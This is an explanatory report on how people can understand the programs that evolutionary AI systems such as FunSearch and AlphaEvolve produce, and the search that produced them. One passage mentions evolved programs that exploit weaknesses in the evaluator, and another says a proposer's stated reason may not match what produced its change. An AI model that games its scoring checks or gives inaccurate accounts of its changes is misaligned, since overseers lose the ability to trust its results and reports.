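# Understanding the program or understanding the search: two kinds of legibility in generate-and-evaluate AI

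## How generate-and-evaluate systems find programs

A generate-and-evaluate system solves problems by guided trial and error. One component, the proposer, writes candidate solutions. Another, the evaluator, automatically tests and scores each one, and the high-scoring candidates go back to the proposer as material for later attempts. In the systems this report covers, the proposer is a large language model (a neural network that produces text or code in response to a written prompt) and the candidates are computer programs. The two best-known examples, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both come from Google DeepMind. They have found new mathematical constructions, better rules for packing items into bins, and changes to the circuits of Google's chips.

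The final artifact is ordinary source code, which anyone who knows the language can read line by line. The search that produced it is harder to follow because it involves thousands or millions of proposals from a model whose inner workings nobody can fully understand.

The method suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues add that the check should give a graded score. With only a pass or fail, the system cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

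### One turn of the loop

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy", but its loop is still the easiest to follow. FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem, which uses a grid in n dimensions where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap round the edge, and the task is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible collections to try them all.

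Before the run, people write the evaluator, a few lines of code that return the size of a valid cap set and reject an invalid one. They also write a skeleton, a fixed program that gives every point a priority, sorts the points by priority, and adds them one at a time, skipping any point that would complete a line. FunSearch rewrites only the function that computes the priorities, which initially returns zero for every point, so the skeleton and the evaluator together determine the search space, the set of candidates the system can consider.

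Now the loop can turn. A database holds the valid priority functions found so far, with their scores. The system picks two of them as parents. To do so it groups functions with identical scores into clusters and chooses cluster i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $T$ is a "temperature". When $T$ is high, every cluster has a fair chance; when it is low, the best cluster nearly always wins. FunSearch lowers $T$ as the stock of programs grows, then resets it and lowers it again, so the run swings between trying odd parents and squeezing the best ones. Within a cluster, shorter functions have better odds.

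The system puts the two parents into a prompt, the weaker one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the header of a version 2 with no body. The prompt consists of code and any comments the user chose to include, and the model continues it by writing the missing body. The evaluator then runs the new function inside the skeleton for several values of n. If the function crashes, runs too long or yields an invalid set, the system discards it. Otherwise the system stores it in the database with its scores, and it may later become a parent. A program's lineage is the recorded chain of earlier programs, prompts and scores that led to it.

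A loop like this can get stuck once one decent idea fills the database, because every prompt then contains that idea and every new program resembles it. FunSearch therefore splits the database into islands, which are sub-populations that evolve independently. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running many small experiments in parallel and ending the weak ones.

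The search used 15 copies of the sampling process, 150 evaluators and on the order of a million proposals. The best result in eight dimensions was a cap set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of that size.

### From single functions to whole programs

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop on larger programs. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved one Python function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a file of several hundred lines in various languages. People mark the blocks of code it can change. A single test may take hours on specialised chips, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Thousands of proposals are enough for AlphaEvolve, while FunSearch used millions.

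The prompt is also richer, with earlier programs and their scores, instructions on how to propose changes, and any background the user adds, which can include whole research papers. The model replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, and often includes an explanation. In one example, where the task is to improve an image classifier, the model first writes that the network has only three blocks of layers, so more capacity and some protection against overfitting should help. Its edits then raise the number of blocks to six and change the optimiser. The explanation a proposer writes for its change is a stated reason, which may or may not be what produced the change.

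People write only part of the system around the model. AlphaEvolve can use a model to draft some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database, and to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity. The results also depend on the loop. When Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution on two test problems, giving the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

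The computer scientist Ernest Davis, an early outside reader, was most struck by the drop from millions of proposals to thousands, and wanted it explained. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) also complained that the team had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, and that it gave no figures for the human hours, failed attempts or computing involved. Readers can't learn these facts about the search from the winning programs.

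AlphaEvolve has since become a product, which Google opened to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 after a private preview. Google supplies the models, the database and the software that builds prompts. The customer provides a working program to start from and, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, has to design the evaluator. If the customer doesn't name a model to propose programs, the service uses a default that depends on when the experiment was created. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default for experiments created since 26 October 2026, the third change of default in four months. The service keeps each candidate's source code, a link to its parent, and a short machine-written summary of the change.

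*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects customer testimonials. The payments company Klarna ran nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks to speed up the training of a model, and its engineers describe rewrites that no engineer would have tried. A research head at the quantum computing firm qBraid was pleased that his team could "read, verify, and understand" what they got back. Inside Google, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system cut surplus writes in the Spanner database by 20% and proposed a chip circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of hardware. A vendor chose all these quotations, so they are weak evidence about how understandable the results are. They do show that some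 customers value being able to follow the result, while others value getting one that nobody would have thought of.

Outsiders can run the loop themselves with *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve that Asankhaya Sharma released within days of Google's announcement. One of its demonstrations fits 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. The first program placed the circles in rings and reached about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal layout had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid had reached 2.32. The final program replaced hand-placed patterns with a standard optimisation routine and reached 2.634, close to AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Sharma had split the run into two phases and changed the instructions for the second to suggest optimisation techniques, which no one could tell from the final program alone.

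*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, beat AlphaEvolve's packing with only 150 proposals. It screens out near-copies before testing them, and it shifts work among several language models towards whichever has recently produced the largest gains. Several models may therefore contribute to a single lineage of programs.

The newest system of this kind was announced on 23 November 2026. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reports quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes separate teams of Gemini 4 agents, rather like islands, that compared ideas every four hours. No existing machine can run the circuits they designed, so the evaluator could not test them by running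 them. Instead, each idea needed a proof accepted by the proof-checking program Lean before it could enter a shared notebook. The resources needed for one circuit, which simulates nuclear fusion, fell by a factor of 11.8.

### Solution, program, search and model

Talk about these systems easily runs four things together. The cap set result keeps them apart fairly well.

| | In the cap set case | Where it came from | What a person can make out |
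|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 512 points in eight dimensions | Running the program | Every point, though a bare list shows little of its pattern |
| Program | The priority function in its skeleton | People wrote the skeleton, the model wrote the function | All of the code |
| Search | A run of FunSearch | People wrote the loop and the evaluator; chance and the model's proposals settled the course of the run | The rules, and the history if someone kept it, but not why each proposal took the form it did |
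| Model | Codey, a Google model for writing code | People wrote the training procedure; training set the model's internal numbers | The prompt and the reply, but not what leads from one to the other |

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because the program it evolves may itself be a search. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a recipe that needs 48 and also works when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimiser, which then produced the recipe when it was run. It started from a standard optimiser and changed it through 15 mutations, which added random noise, new penalty terms and different settings. A person who reads the finished optimiser learns how the computer searched for the recipe but almost nothing about why 48 multiplications are enough.

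The people who set up a run decide which kind of program to evolve. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build the solution directly work better for highly symmetric solutions, and that evolved search programs work better for less symmetric ones. If they are right, readers will also tend to learn the least about a solution from its program when the problem has the least pattern to find.

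### What "opaque" means

On Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for explaining what it does. Opacity is relative to a person, so a page of Python is opaque to a reader who never learned to program. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses for neural networks. A process is essentially opaque to people if their nature prevents them from ever knowing the relevant steps. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that the usual accounts attribute opacity to people's lack of skill, poor practice or natural limits. In the proposer, the trained network is the part nobody can survey. The training procedure is well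 understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students write it themselves in a first course. Whether better tools will make trained networks less opaque is an open question, but the weaker sense of opacity is enough to describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as they stand.

### Two questions

Google has advertised the readability of the results from the start. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that the system "isn't a black box", because "it generates programs that describe how those solutions were arrived at". They credit this partly to the preference for short code. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked with them, said of the solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." Beyer (2026) promises "human-readable, optimized code" in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.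 Novikov and colleagues give interpretability as one reason for choosing evolved code over a neural network to help schedule work in Google's data centres.

The claim about FunSearch is true of the solution. The priority function describes how the 512 points arise, since anyone can run it and watch the set grow, but it does not describe how FunSearch arrived at that function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could say only that they believe the model makes little use of context about the problem and serves as a source of varied, grammatical code with an occasional interesting idea. That is a sensible guess about a model that was given two functions at a time, but it does not explain why any particular line appeared.

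Artifact legibility is whether a person can understand the program such a system finds, in the sense of following it, predicting its behaviour and saying why it works. Search-process legibility is whether a person can understand how and why the system arrived at that program. The first does not require the second, since Ellenberg could learn mathematics from what FunSearch produced without anyone knowing why Codey had written it.

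## When an evolved program can be called understood

Artifact legibility has three grades, each harder to reach than the last. A reader can *follow* a program if they can say what each line computes. They can *predict* it if they can say what it will do on a new input without running it or working through all its arithmetic. They can *explain* it if they can say why it outperforms competing programs and where it will fail. Anyone who knows Python can follow most short functions. Predicting requires a way to skip some of the computation, and explaining usually requires facts about the problem that are not in the program.

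The bin-packing programs from FunSearch make a good test, because outside experts have tried hard to understand them. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rules of thumb are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin with enough room. The skeleton then puts the item in the highest-scoring bin, choosing the earliest if several tie.

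Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) checked this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They took the best program for each of two streams of items and called the programs c12 and c14.

### c12: a long list that gives way to reading

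c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It considers only the space that would remain in a bin once the item was in, and takes the bin's score from a list.

| Space left over | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

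An item of size 60 could go into a part-filled bin with 75 units free or an empty bin with 150 free. The part-filled bin would have 15 units left over, which scores 0.97. The empty bin would have 90 left over, which scores 0.99. So c12 opens the empty bin, while best fit would use the part-filled one.

Opening a new bin for the 60 can save a bin later. No item in the stream is smaller than 20, so putting the 60 in the old bin would waste the 15 units left there. If the old bin keeps its 75 free units, c12 can still use it for an item of 68 to 75, which would nearly fill it, or for one of 20 to 53, which would leave room for another item. Those two ranges cover 42 of the 81 possible sizes. Suppose the next items measure 72 and 85. c12 puts the 72 in the old bin, leaving 3 units, and the 85 in the newer one, leaving 5, so it uses two bins in total. Best fit, having put the 60 in the old bin,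 opens a second bin for the 72 and a third for the 85.

But if the stream had ended with the 60, c12 would have used two bins where one was enough. Holding a bin open helps only if a suitable item arrives later, and items of 68 to 75 make up about a tenth of the stream. The simulations by Herrmann and Pallez fit this account. With fewer than 90 items, c12 does worse than best fit on average, but with 500 items it uses about 2% fewer bins.

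So people can follow, predict and explain c12, but explaining it takes a description of the stream as well as the code. Someone with only the code could predict every decision without knowing why 7 and 21 were good cutoffs.

c12 can mislead even a careful reader, because its scores from 0.9 to 0.98 have no effect. They appear to rank middling bins, with 9 units left over scoring worse than 12. But an empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so c12 never picks a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left over. Herrmann and Pallez note that deleting ten lines of the program would not change any decision. They reduced it to a simpler rule, which uses best fit among the bins that would be left nearly full and otherwise uses first fit among those that would have more than 21 units to spare. The simpler rule used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of 1,000 test streams, and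 the two never differed by more than one bin.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already seen part of this. They reported that several of their evolved programs choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and that best fit leaves gaps of 18 or 19 units that no item can fill. They also say they made the published programs easier to read by deleting unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments, so anyone who judges FunSearch's legibility from the printed code is judging an edited version. The idle ranking in c12 survived the editing, perhaps because those lines run but never affect the result.

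### c14: three lines that do not

c14 is for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, in which sizes cluster around the middle and small items are rare. It performs extremely well. On a stream of 100,000 items it used only 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

The working part of the program is three lines long. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units free, where the emptiest bin has $c$ units free, the first line computes

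$$f(b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

The second line negates this value for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. The third line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

All of this is fairly easy to follow, and the effect of two of the lines is also easy to predict. The value of $f$ mostly falls as $b$ grows, so after the signs change, the emptiest bin has the best score unless the item fits some bin exactly. With only those two lines, the program would put each item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there was one, and otherwise open a new bin.

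The third line makes the scores depend on the order in which the bins are listed. For an item of size 50 and three bins with 60, 80 and 100 units free, where the 100-unit bin is empty, the scores after the first two lines are about −33.5, −10.6 and −4.1. The table gives the final scores for two orders of the list.

| Free units, in list order | Final scores | Bin chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | The one with 80 free |
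| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | The empty one |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows. Only the order of the two part-filled bins differs, and it's hard to see why that should decide where an item of 50 belongs. A reader can work out any single case like this by hand, but to predict what c14 will do, they need to know every bin, its place in the list, and all the resulting scores.

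Herrmann and Pallez consider reading the code insufficient from the third line on, so they turned to experiments. They had noticed that a bin tends to score well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full. This suggested comparing c14 with worst fit, a rule that puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. They ran both on 50,000 items. When both put an item in a bin already in use, it was usually the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin where worst fit would not, mainly when worst fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free. They therefore summarize c14 as a rule that takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses worst fit if that leaves more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin.

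Herrmann and Pallez put the threshold at 21, a number that does not appear in the code. It makes sense because only about 8% of the items are smaller than 20, so few could ever use a gap of that size. c14 seems to exploit the same fact as c12. The summary is rough, and they say that the program departs from it more than negligibly. In the second row of the table above, for example, worst fit would have left 30 units, but c14 opened a new bin.

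Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c14 is not interpretable, and that studying it was no different from studying a black box. They use the 2016 standard of Kim and colleagues, who call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They then ask a harder question, whether anyone could have told from the code that the program would beat best fit. This shift from predicting to explaining doesn't affect the verdict on c14, which fails both tests, but it would be unfair to c12. A reader can predict every decision c12 makes from its code without being able to foresee that those decisions will beat best fit.

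### Two thresholds in place of both programs

If c12 and c14 work for the same reason, a program built directly on that reason should do as well. Herrmann and Pallez wrote one with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If placing the item would leave at most about a units free in some bin, the program chooses the bin that would have the least space left. Otherwise it uses first fit, best fit or worst fit to choose among the bins that would have at least about b units left. If there are none, it opens a new bin.

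| Stream | Version | Bins saved against the evolved program | Bins saved against best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, capacity 150 | First fit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull, capacity 100 | Worst fit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

These are averages. On the Weibull stream, the rule also beat EoH by 0.15%. EoH is a later evolved program with an explanatory comment on nearly every line.

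The margin over c14 is small. Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each problem after trying many pairs, and picking the best of many noisy scores slightly overstates the winner's performance. But several other pairs did about as well, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice. The margin matters less than the fact that anyone can state the rule in three sentences, with no loss of performance. Tuning it took minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch result takes about a million proposals.

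The rule also makes the program's failures easier to predict without running it. If every item in the stream is smaller than b, the program will keep leaving about b units empty in each bin, so for capacity c it can need up to c/(c − b) times the best possible number of bins. With a capacity of 150 and b = 24, that is up to 19% more bins than necessary.

Both c12 and c14 do badly when the distribution changes. On one Weibull stream with larger items, c14 did so poorly that Herrmann and Pallez left it off their chart. They concede that their own rule, with a and b fixed, is just as specialised. But its user knows which numbers to change, and roughly in which direction, because b is related to the smallest item sizes that occur often.

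The two-threshold rule could be counted as a success for FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed that researchers study what the system finds and take ideas from it. Herrmann and Pallez admit that they did this, and that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. But they deny that the programs contained the insight, since the pattern emerged from watching them run. That seems right for c14 but is less convincing for c12, where the numbers 7 and 21 appear explicitly in the code, close in value to the 5 and 24 in the replacement.

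They could find no earlier research on either of these streams, and they suggest that best fit may have been easy to beat because nobody had tried. If so, the replacement is simple partly because the problem is easy, and evolved programs for harder problems may not reduce to anything as simple.

### When reading led to new mathematics

The best evidence on the other side comes from FunSearch's work on cap sets in high dimensions. Mathematicians describe how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added with a number C, the capacity, such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points. C was already known to be at most 2.756. Lower limits come from admissible sets, collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

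FunSearch evolved a function that builds an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries, 7 of them nonzero. This set alone raised the lower limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the function. It loops over positions 0 to 11, but except when looking up entries, it uses only the position's remainder after division by 4. It therefore treats positions 0, 4 and 8 alike, as it does 1, 5 and 9, and so on. Each condition also compares entries only within one of these groups of three, so rotating the three entries within a group doesn't change the vector's priority.

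That is a prediction about every possible input, made by reading alone. It did not prove that the finished set was symmetric, because the skeleton skips vectors that clash with ones it has already added, which could have broken the symmetry. The researchers checked that it was symmetric. They then guessed that other large admissible sets might be symmetric too, and rewrote the skeleton so that FunSearch would consider only symmetric sets. This left far fewer candidates to search, so FunSearch could handle longer vectors. A set of 237,984 vectors, each with 24 entries, raised the limit to 2.2202. The total gain, from 2.2180, was the largest in 20 years.

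The symmetry was useful even without a full explanation. The researchers could say what the function was doing, but not why good admissible sets should be symmetric. They suspect that FunSearch favoured symmetric sets partly because these take less code to describe. If so, the symmetry may be due as much to the search's bias toward short programs as to the mathematics.

Reading the program also helped the researchers understand the set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The program adds points in a definite order, and they noticed that the first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. They also used the fact that the code checks whether entries in mirrored positions are equal. From these clues they wrote an explicit recipe with four blocks of 128 points, and found it strikingly similar to the Hill cap, a well-known 112-point set in six dimensions.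 Most of this would have been hard to see in an unordered list of the points.

One likely reason that reading the program worked here but failed on c14 is that a cap set or an admissible set is a fixed object. A regularity in the code that builds it tends to leave a regularity in the object, which people can check directly. c14's quality, by contrast, depends on how it performs on a long random stream of items, and that is not written down anywhere in the program.

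### Asking for simple programs

Before they settled on the symmetry, the cap set researchers ran FunSearch again on the function they already had, with a small bonus for ranking vectors outside the set below those inside it. They hoped that a function that described the set more tightly would be easier to interpret. The new version was longer, with nine conditions instead of four, but they found the groups of three easier to see in it.

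In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) scored programs on simplicity as well as predictive accuracy. They used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that predict a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people playing 300-round games against simple bots, and from four language models playing the same bots. A program scored well if it predicted moves it had not been fitted to and had a low Halstead effort. Halstead effort is a software engineering measure that estimates how hard code is to understand from the number and variety of its operators and operands.

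Many of the resulting programs predicted almost equally well but differed a lot in complexity. For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues therefore chose the simplest program within 0.005 of the best predictive score.

The chosen programs are similar in outline. Each tracks how well its moves have worked and forecasts the opponent's next move, but the forecasts differ. The program for human players counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors, which takes three numbers. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash keep nine numbers because they count moves separately for each preceding move, and the program for GPT-5.1 keeps 27. This would explain why those three models won more often than people did. The difference also shows in how well the programs predict play. The human program predicted the language models less well than their own programs did, and the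 models' programs predicted people less well than the human program did.

The best evolved programs were legible and still predicted human moves about as well as a neural network did, and they predicted the moves of the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 better than the network did. But understanding a program doesn't guarantee understanding the player whose moves it predicts. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses about how people and models decide. When dozens of programs fit almost equally well, a rule that picks the simplest will tend to make players look simple, and a different tolerance for differences in fit might have picked a program that explains the moves differently.

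### A gadget with no evident reason

Some evolved results are useful even though they resist explanation. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve this exactly, so they study how close a fast method can get. The best earlier result was that no fast method can guarantee more than 98.83% of the optimum, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Nagda and colleagues lowered this limit to 98.7%.

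Proofs of this kind use gadgets, small fixed networks that each represent one piece of a problem already known to be hard, here a single equation. Anyone who could solve the network problem well could then also solve the hard problem. People have usually designed gadgets by hand, and good ones tend to have small whole-number weights. AlphaEvolve found gadgets of this sort for the three-group version of the network problem. No link in them has a weight above 3, the resulting limit is the simple fraction 55/57, and the researchers showed that one of the gadgets, with nine nodes, is the best possible of its kind.

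The four-group gadget, by contrast, has 19 nodes and link weights ranging from 1 to 1,429. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that tried out weights that didn't have to be whole numbers, and the final values come from scaling and rounding what it found. A person can read the list of links and weights, but the list doesn't explain why one link should weigh over a thousand times as much as another. The search program would be no more help than the one behind the 48-multiplication recipe.

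People can still check the gadget. A general theorem turns any gadget into a limit on approximation, given the best score the gadget can reach when the equation holds and when it fails. A computer can find those scores by trying every way of assigning the nodes to groups, on the order of 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) assignments. During the search, AlphaEvolve used a much faster checker that it had itself evolved, but Nagda and colleagues ran the exhaustive check on the final gadget, and the resulting limit depends only on that check. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes the method as replacing one finite piece of a proof while leaving its connection to the rest intact.

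Other researchers can build on the theorem that uses the gadget without knowing why the gadget's weights work. The biologist Matthew Carter, who distinguishes understanding what AI systems produce from seeing inside them, warns in *The Legibility Problem* that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". As a general rule this is too strong. Carter's own example of metformin is also a counterexample, since millions of people take this diabetes drug although its mechanism is still not fully understood. People did need to understand the gadget's place in the proof, which human mathematicians had worked out beforehand.

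### What program length does

FunSearch's preference for short programs makes its results easier to follow, because a reader has fewer lines to read and is less likely to make a mistake.

A program's length is a poor guide to how easy its behaviour is to predict. c12 is several times as long as c14 but far easier to predict, because each bin's score in c12 depends on that bin alone, while the third line of c14 makes each score also depend on the neighbouring bin. A count of operators and operands, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would miss this difference, because it treats subtracting a neighbour's score much like any other subtraction.

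Another FunSearch program shows how much a short formula can hide. It is for the same stream as c12 and does slightly worse. Written out, it gives each bin a penalty of

$$1.56\,b - s - 4\ln b + 0.16$$

and if the penalty comes out larger than $s$, it replaces it with $0.56\,s$. The bin with the lowest penalty gets the item. That is all there is to follow, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it simple. But what does it do? For an item of size 60, working through the numbers shows that it prefers a bin with at most 10 units left over to an empty one, accepts a bin with at least 29 left over on equal terms with an empty one, and avoids everything in between. Given the earlier choice between 75 and 150 free units, it too opens the new bin. So this is the tight-or-roomy strategy of c12 again, with thresholds that shift with the size of the item and appear nowhere in the code. The longer program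 is the one that puts its thresholds where people can see them.

Length matters least for explaining why a program works. The reason c12 works lies in the stream of items, and it would be the same if the program were twice as long. A short program may even be harder to explain if it is short because it combines several ideas into one formula. In the admissible set case, the longer function was more revealing.

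Length is also hard to measure once programs call on other software. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026) evolve Python programs that prepare a table of data and train a classifier on it. They present the ability to inspect and edit these programs as a main advantage over older systems. The programs are ordinary code, so a practitioner can see which learning method each one uses. But a single line may train a whole model, whose predictions depend on the data as well as the code. The programs also have a median of 12 adjustable values, with defaults that the language model chose. A reader can find these values quickly but still need experiments to learn what changing one does.

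## What it would mean to understand the search

OpenEvolve's circle-packing run ended with a program that uses a standard optimisation routine to solve the problem instead of placing the circles in a pattern. Understanding how the search reached that program could mean any of five things.

| Kind of knowledge | The question about the circle-packing run | What an answer would let someone do |
|---|---|---|
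| Lineage | Which earlier programs, prompts and scores led here? | Find the step where the score jumped or an error came in, and restart from there |
| Stated reasons | What did the model write when it proposed the routine? | Grasp the idea quickly and form a guess to test |
| Regularities | How often does the model propose such a routine, and after which prompts? | Write better prompts and forecast later proposals |
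| Mechanism | What inside the network produced this reply to this prompt? | Work out what another prompt would have produced, and check the stated reason |
| Source | Which training texts did the idea come from? | Credit earlier work and judge how new the idea is |

A person can have the complete lineage and every stated reason while knowing nothing about the mechanism or the source.

### What a run leaves behind

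Lineage is the easiest of the five to get, because the system already has to store earlier programs to reuse them. *GigaEvo* (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that keeps each program's source code, scores and parents, along with the output of every test and analysis. A complete record would also name the model that generated each proposal, since both ShinkaEvolve and GigaEvo can divide the work among several models.

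GigaEvo also has a language model compare programs with their parents and write down what changed and why the score moved. In a sample note, the model attributes a gain of 0.19 to a clearer output format, which is a guess based on the code and the scores. A different model may have written the change, in which case the note is not the proposer's stated reason. But the notes go into later prompts, so even a mistaken one can affect what the search finds.

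Parentage can also mean different things in different systems. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves formulas to predict share returns. When it combines two formulas, one supplies the main structure and the other supplies a single replacement part, and the system records which parent supplied which. In FunSearch, a program's parents are the programs that were in the prompt, and the model may have borrowed heavily from both or ignored one of them.

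Liu and colleagues call the step from prompt to offspring "implicit", but they used lineage without knowing what happens in that step. To keep one successful family from crowding out the rest, their system counts each family's members and gives small families extra chances to reproduce. The average structural distance between formulas, by their measure, rose from 0.509 to 0.747.

Stated reasons are plentiful too, but they vary in how informative they are, which is a separate question from whether they are true. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. At one point the model's output announced "something truly outlandish, a 'Crazy Ivan' maneuver", named after a submarine manoeuvre in a Tom Clancy novel. The remark signals a change of direction but gives no reason for it. The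 mathematicians learned from the code instead. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank from about 50 lines to about five when the number of cards was a power of two, and the short version led the group to a structure that nobody had expected.

### How people cope with the record

In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what people can do with all this material. They first interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students with experience in designing or optimising algorithms. Each thought aloud while exploring a finished ShinkaEvolve run of about 50 programs for planning a drone's flight path. All eight read code fluently, but six were new to evolutionary algorithms.

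ShinkaEvolve's interface showed participants the family tree, the scores, the code changes and the model's descriptions of those changes. One participant complained of "lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Two said the model's descriptions were the most helpful part, although they were easy to miss. A co-author with long experience of the interface, whom Liang and colleagues interviewed separately, had taken to pasting code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The participants could see the family tree, but they wanted to know which strategies the search had tried and which looked promising.

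In response, Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro, an interface that draws the family tree as a set of rings, groups programs by strategy, summarises the run, and includes a chat assistant that explains code. People can also intervene by suggesting a change, merging two programs, banning a program from becoming a parent, or pausing the run.

Twelve people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, then compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface. Each used both, on two different problems, in an order that varied between participants. They rated how well each interface helped them understand the run on a scale of 1 to 7, and the median was 6 for EvoMaestro and 5 for ShinkaEvolve. Their median workload, on a standard questionnaire where lower is better, was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve. Frustration was 2 with EvoMaestro and 4 with ShinkaEvolve. Their ratings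 of their own effort and success at the tasks hardly differed between the two.

All of these figures are self-ratings. The tasks included describing the main strategies and finding programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. Those answers could have been scored, but Liang and colleagues report no accuracy scores. The study therefore shows that people felt they understood more. This is weaker evidence of actual understanding than it may seem, because people rated the chat assistant highest, and Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but incorrect. A fluent wrong explanation could raise a self-rating as much as a right one. The map of strategies can also mislead, because by default the system builds it from the model's descriptions and reasoning, so a program with a misleading description can be put in the wrong group. Users can switch to a map based on the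 code.

A week-long demonstration better shows how the record is useful, although the user was the same co-author. He was evolving programs to route traffic in a computing cluster, each limited to 50 seconds. While checking the best ones, he saw that none ran longer than 20 seconds. He told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, and the next program scored about 44,500, compared with 44,000 for its parent. One trial can't show that the advice caused the gain, but he needed the timing data to give it.

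The whole demonstration produced just over 200 programs, far fewer than a FunSearch run. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their interface would work even for thousands.

### Patterns without a mechanism

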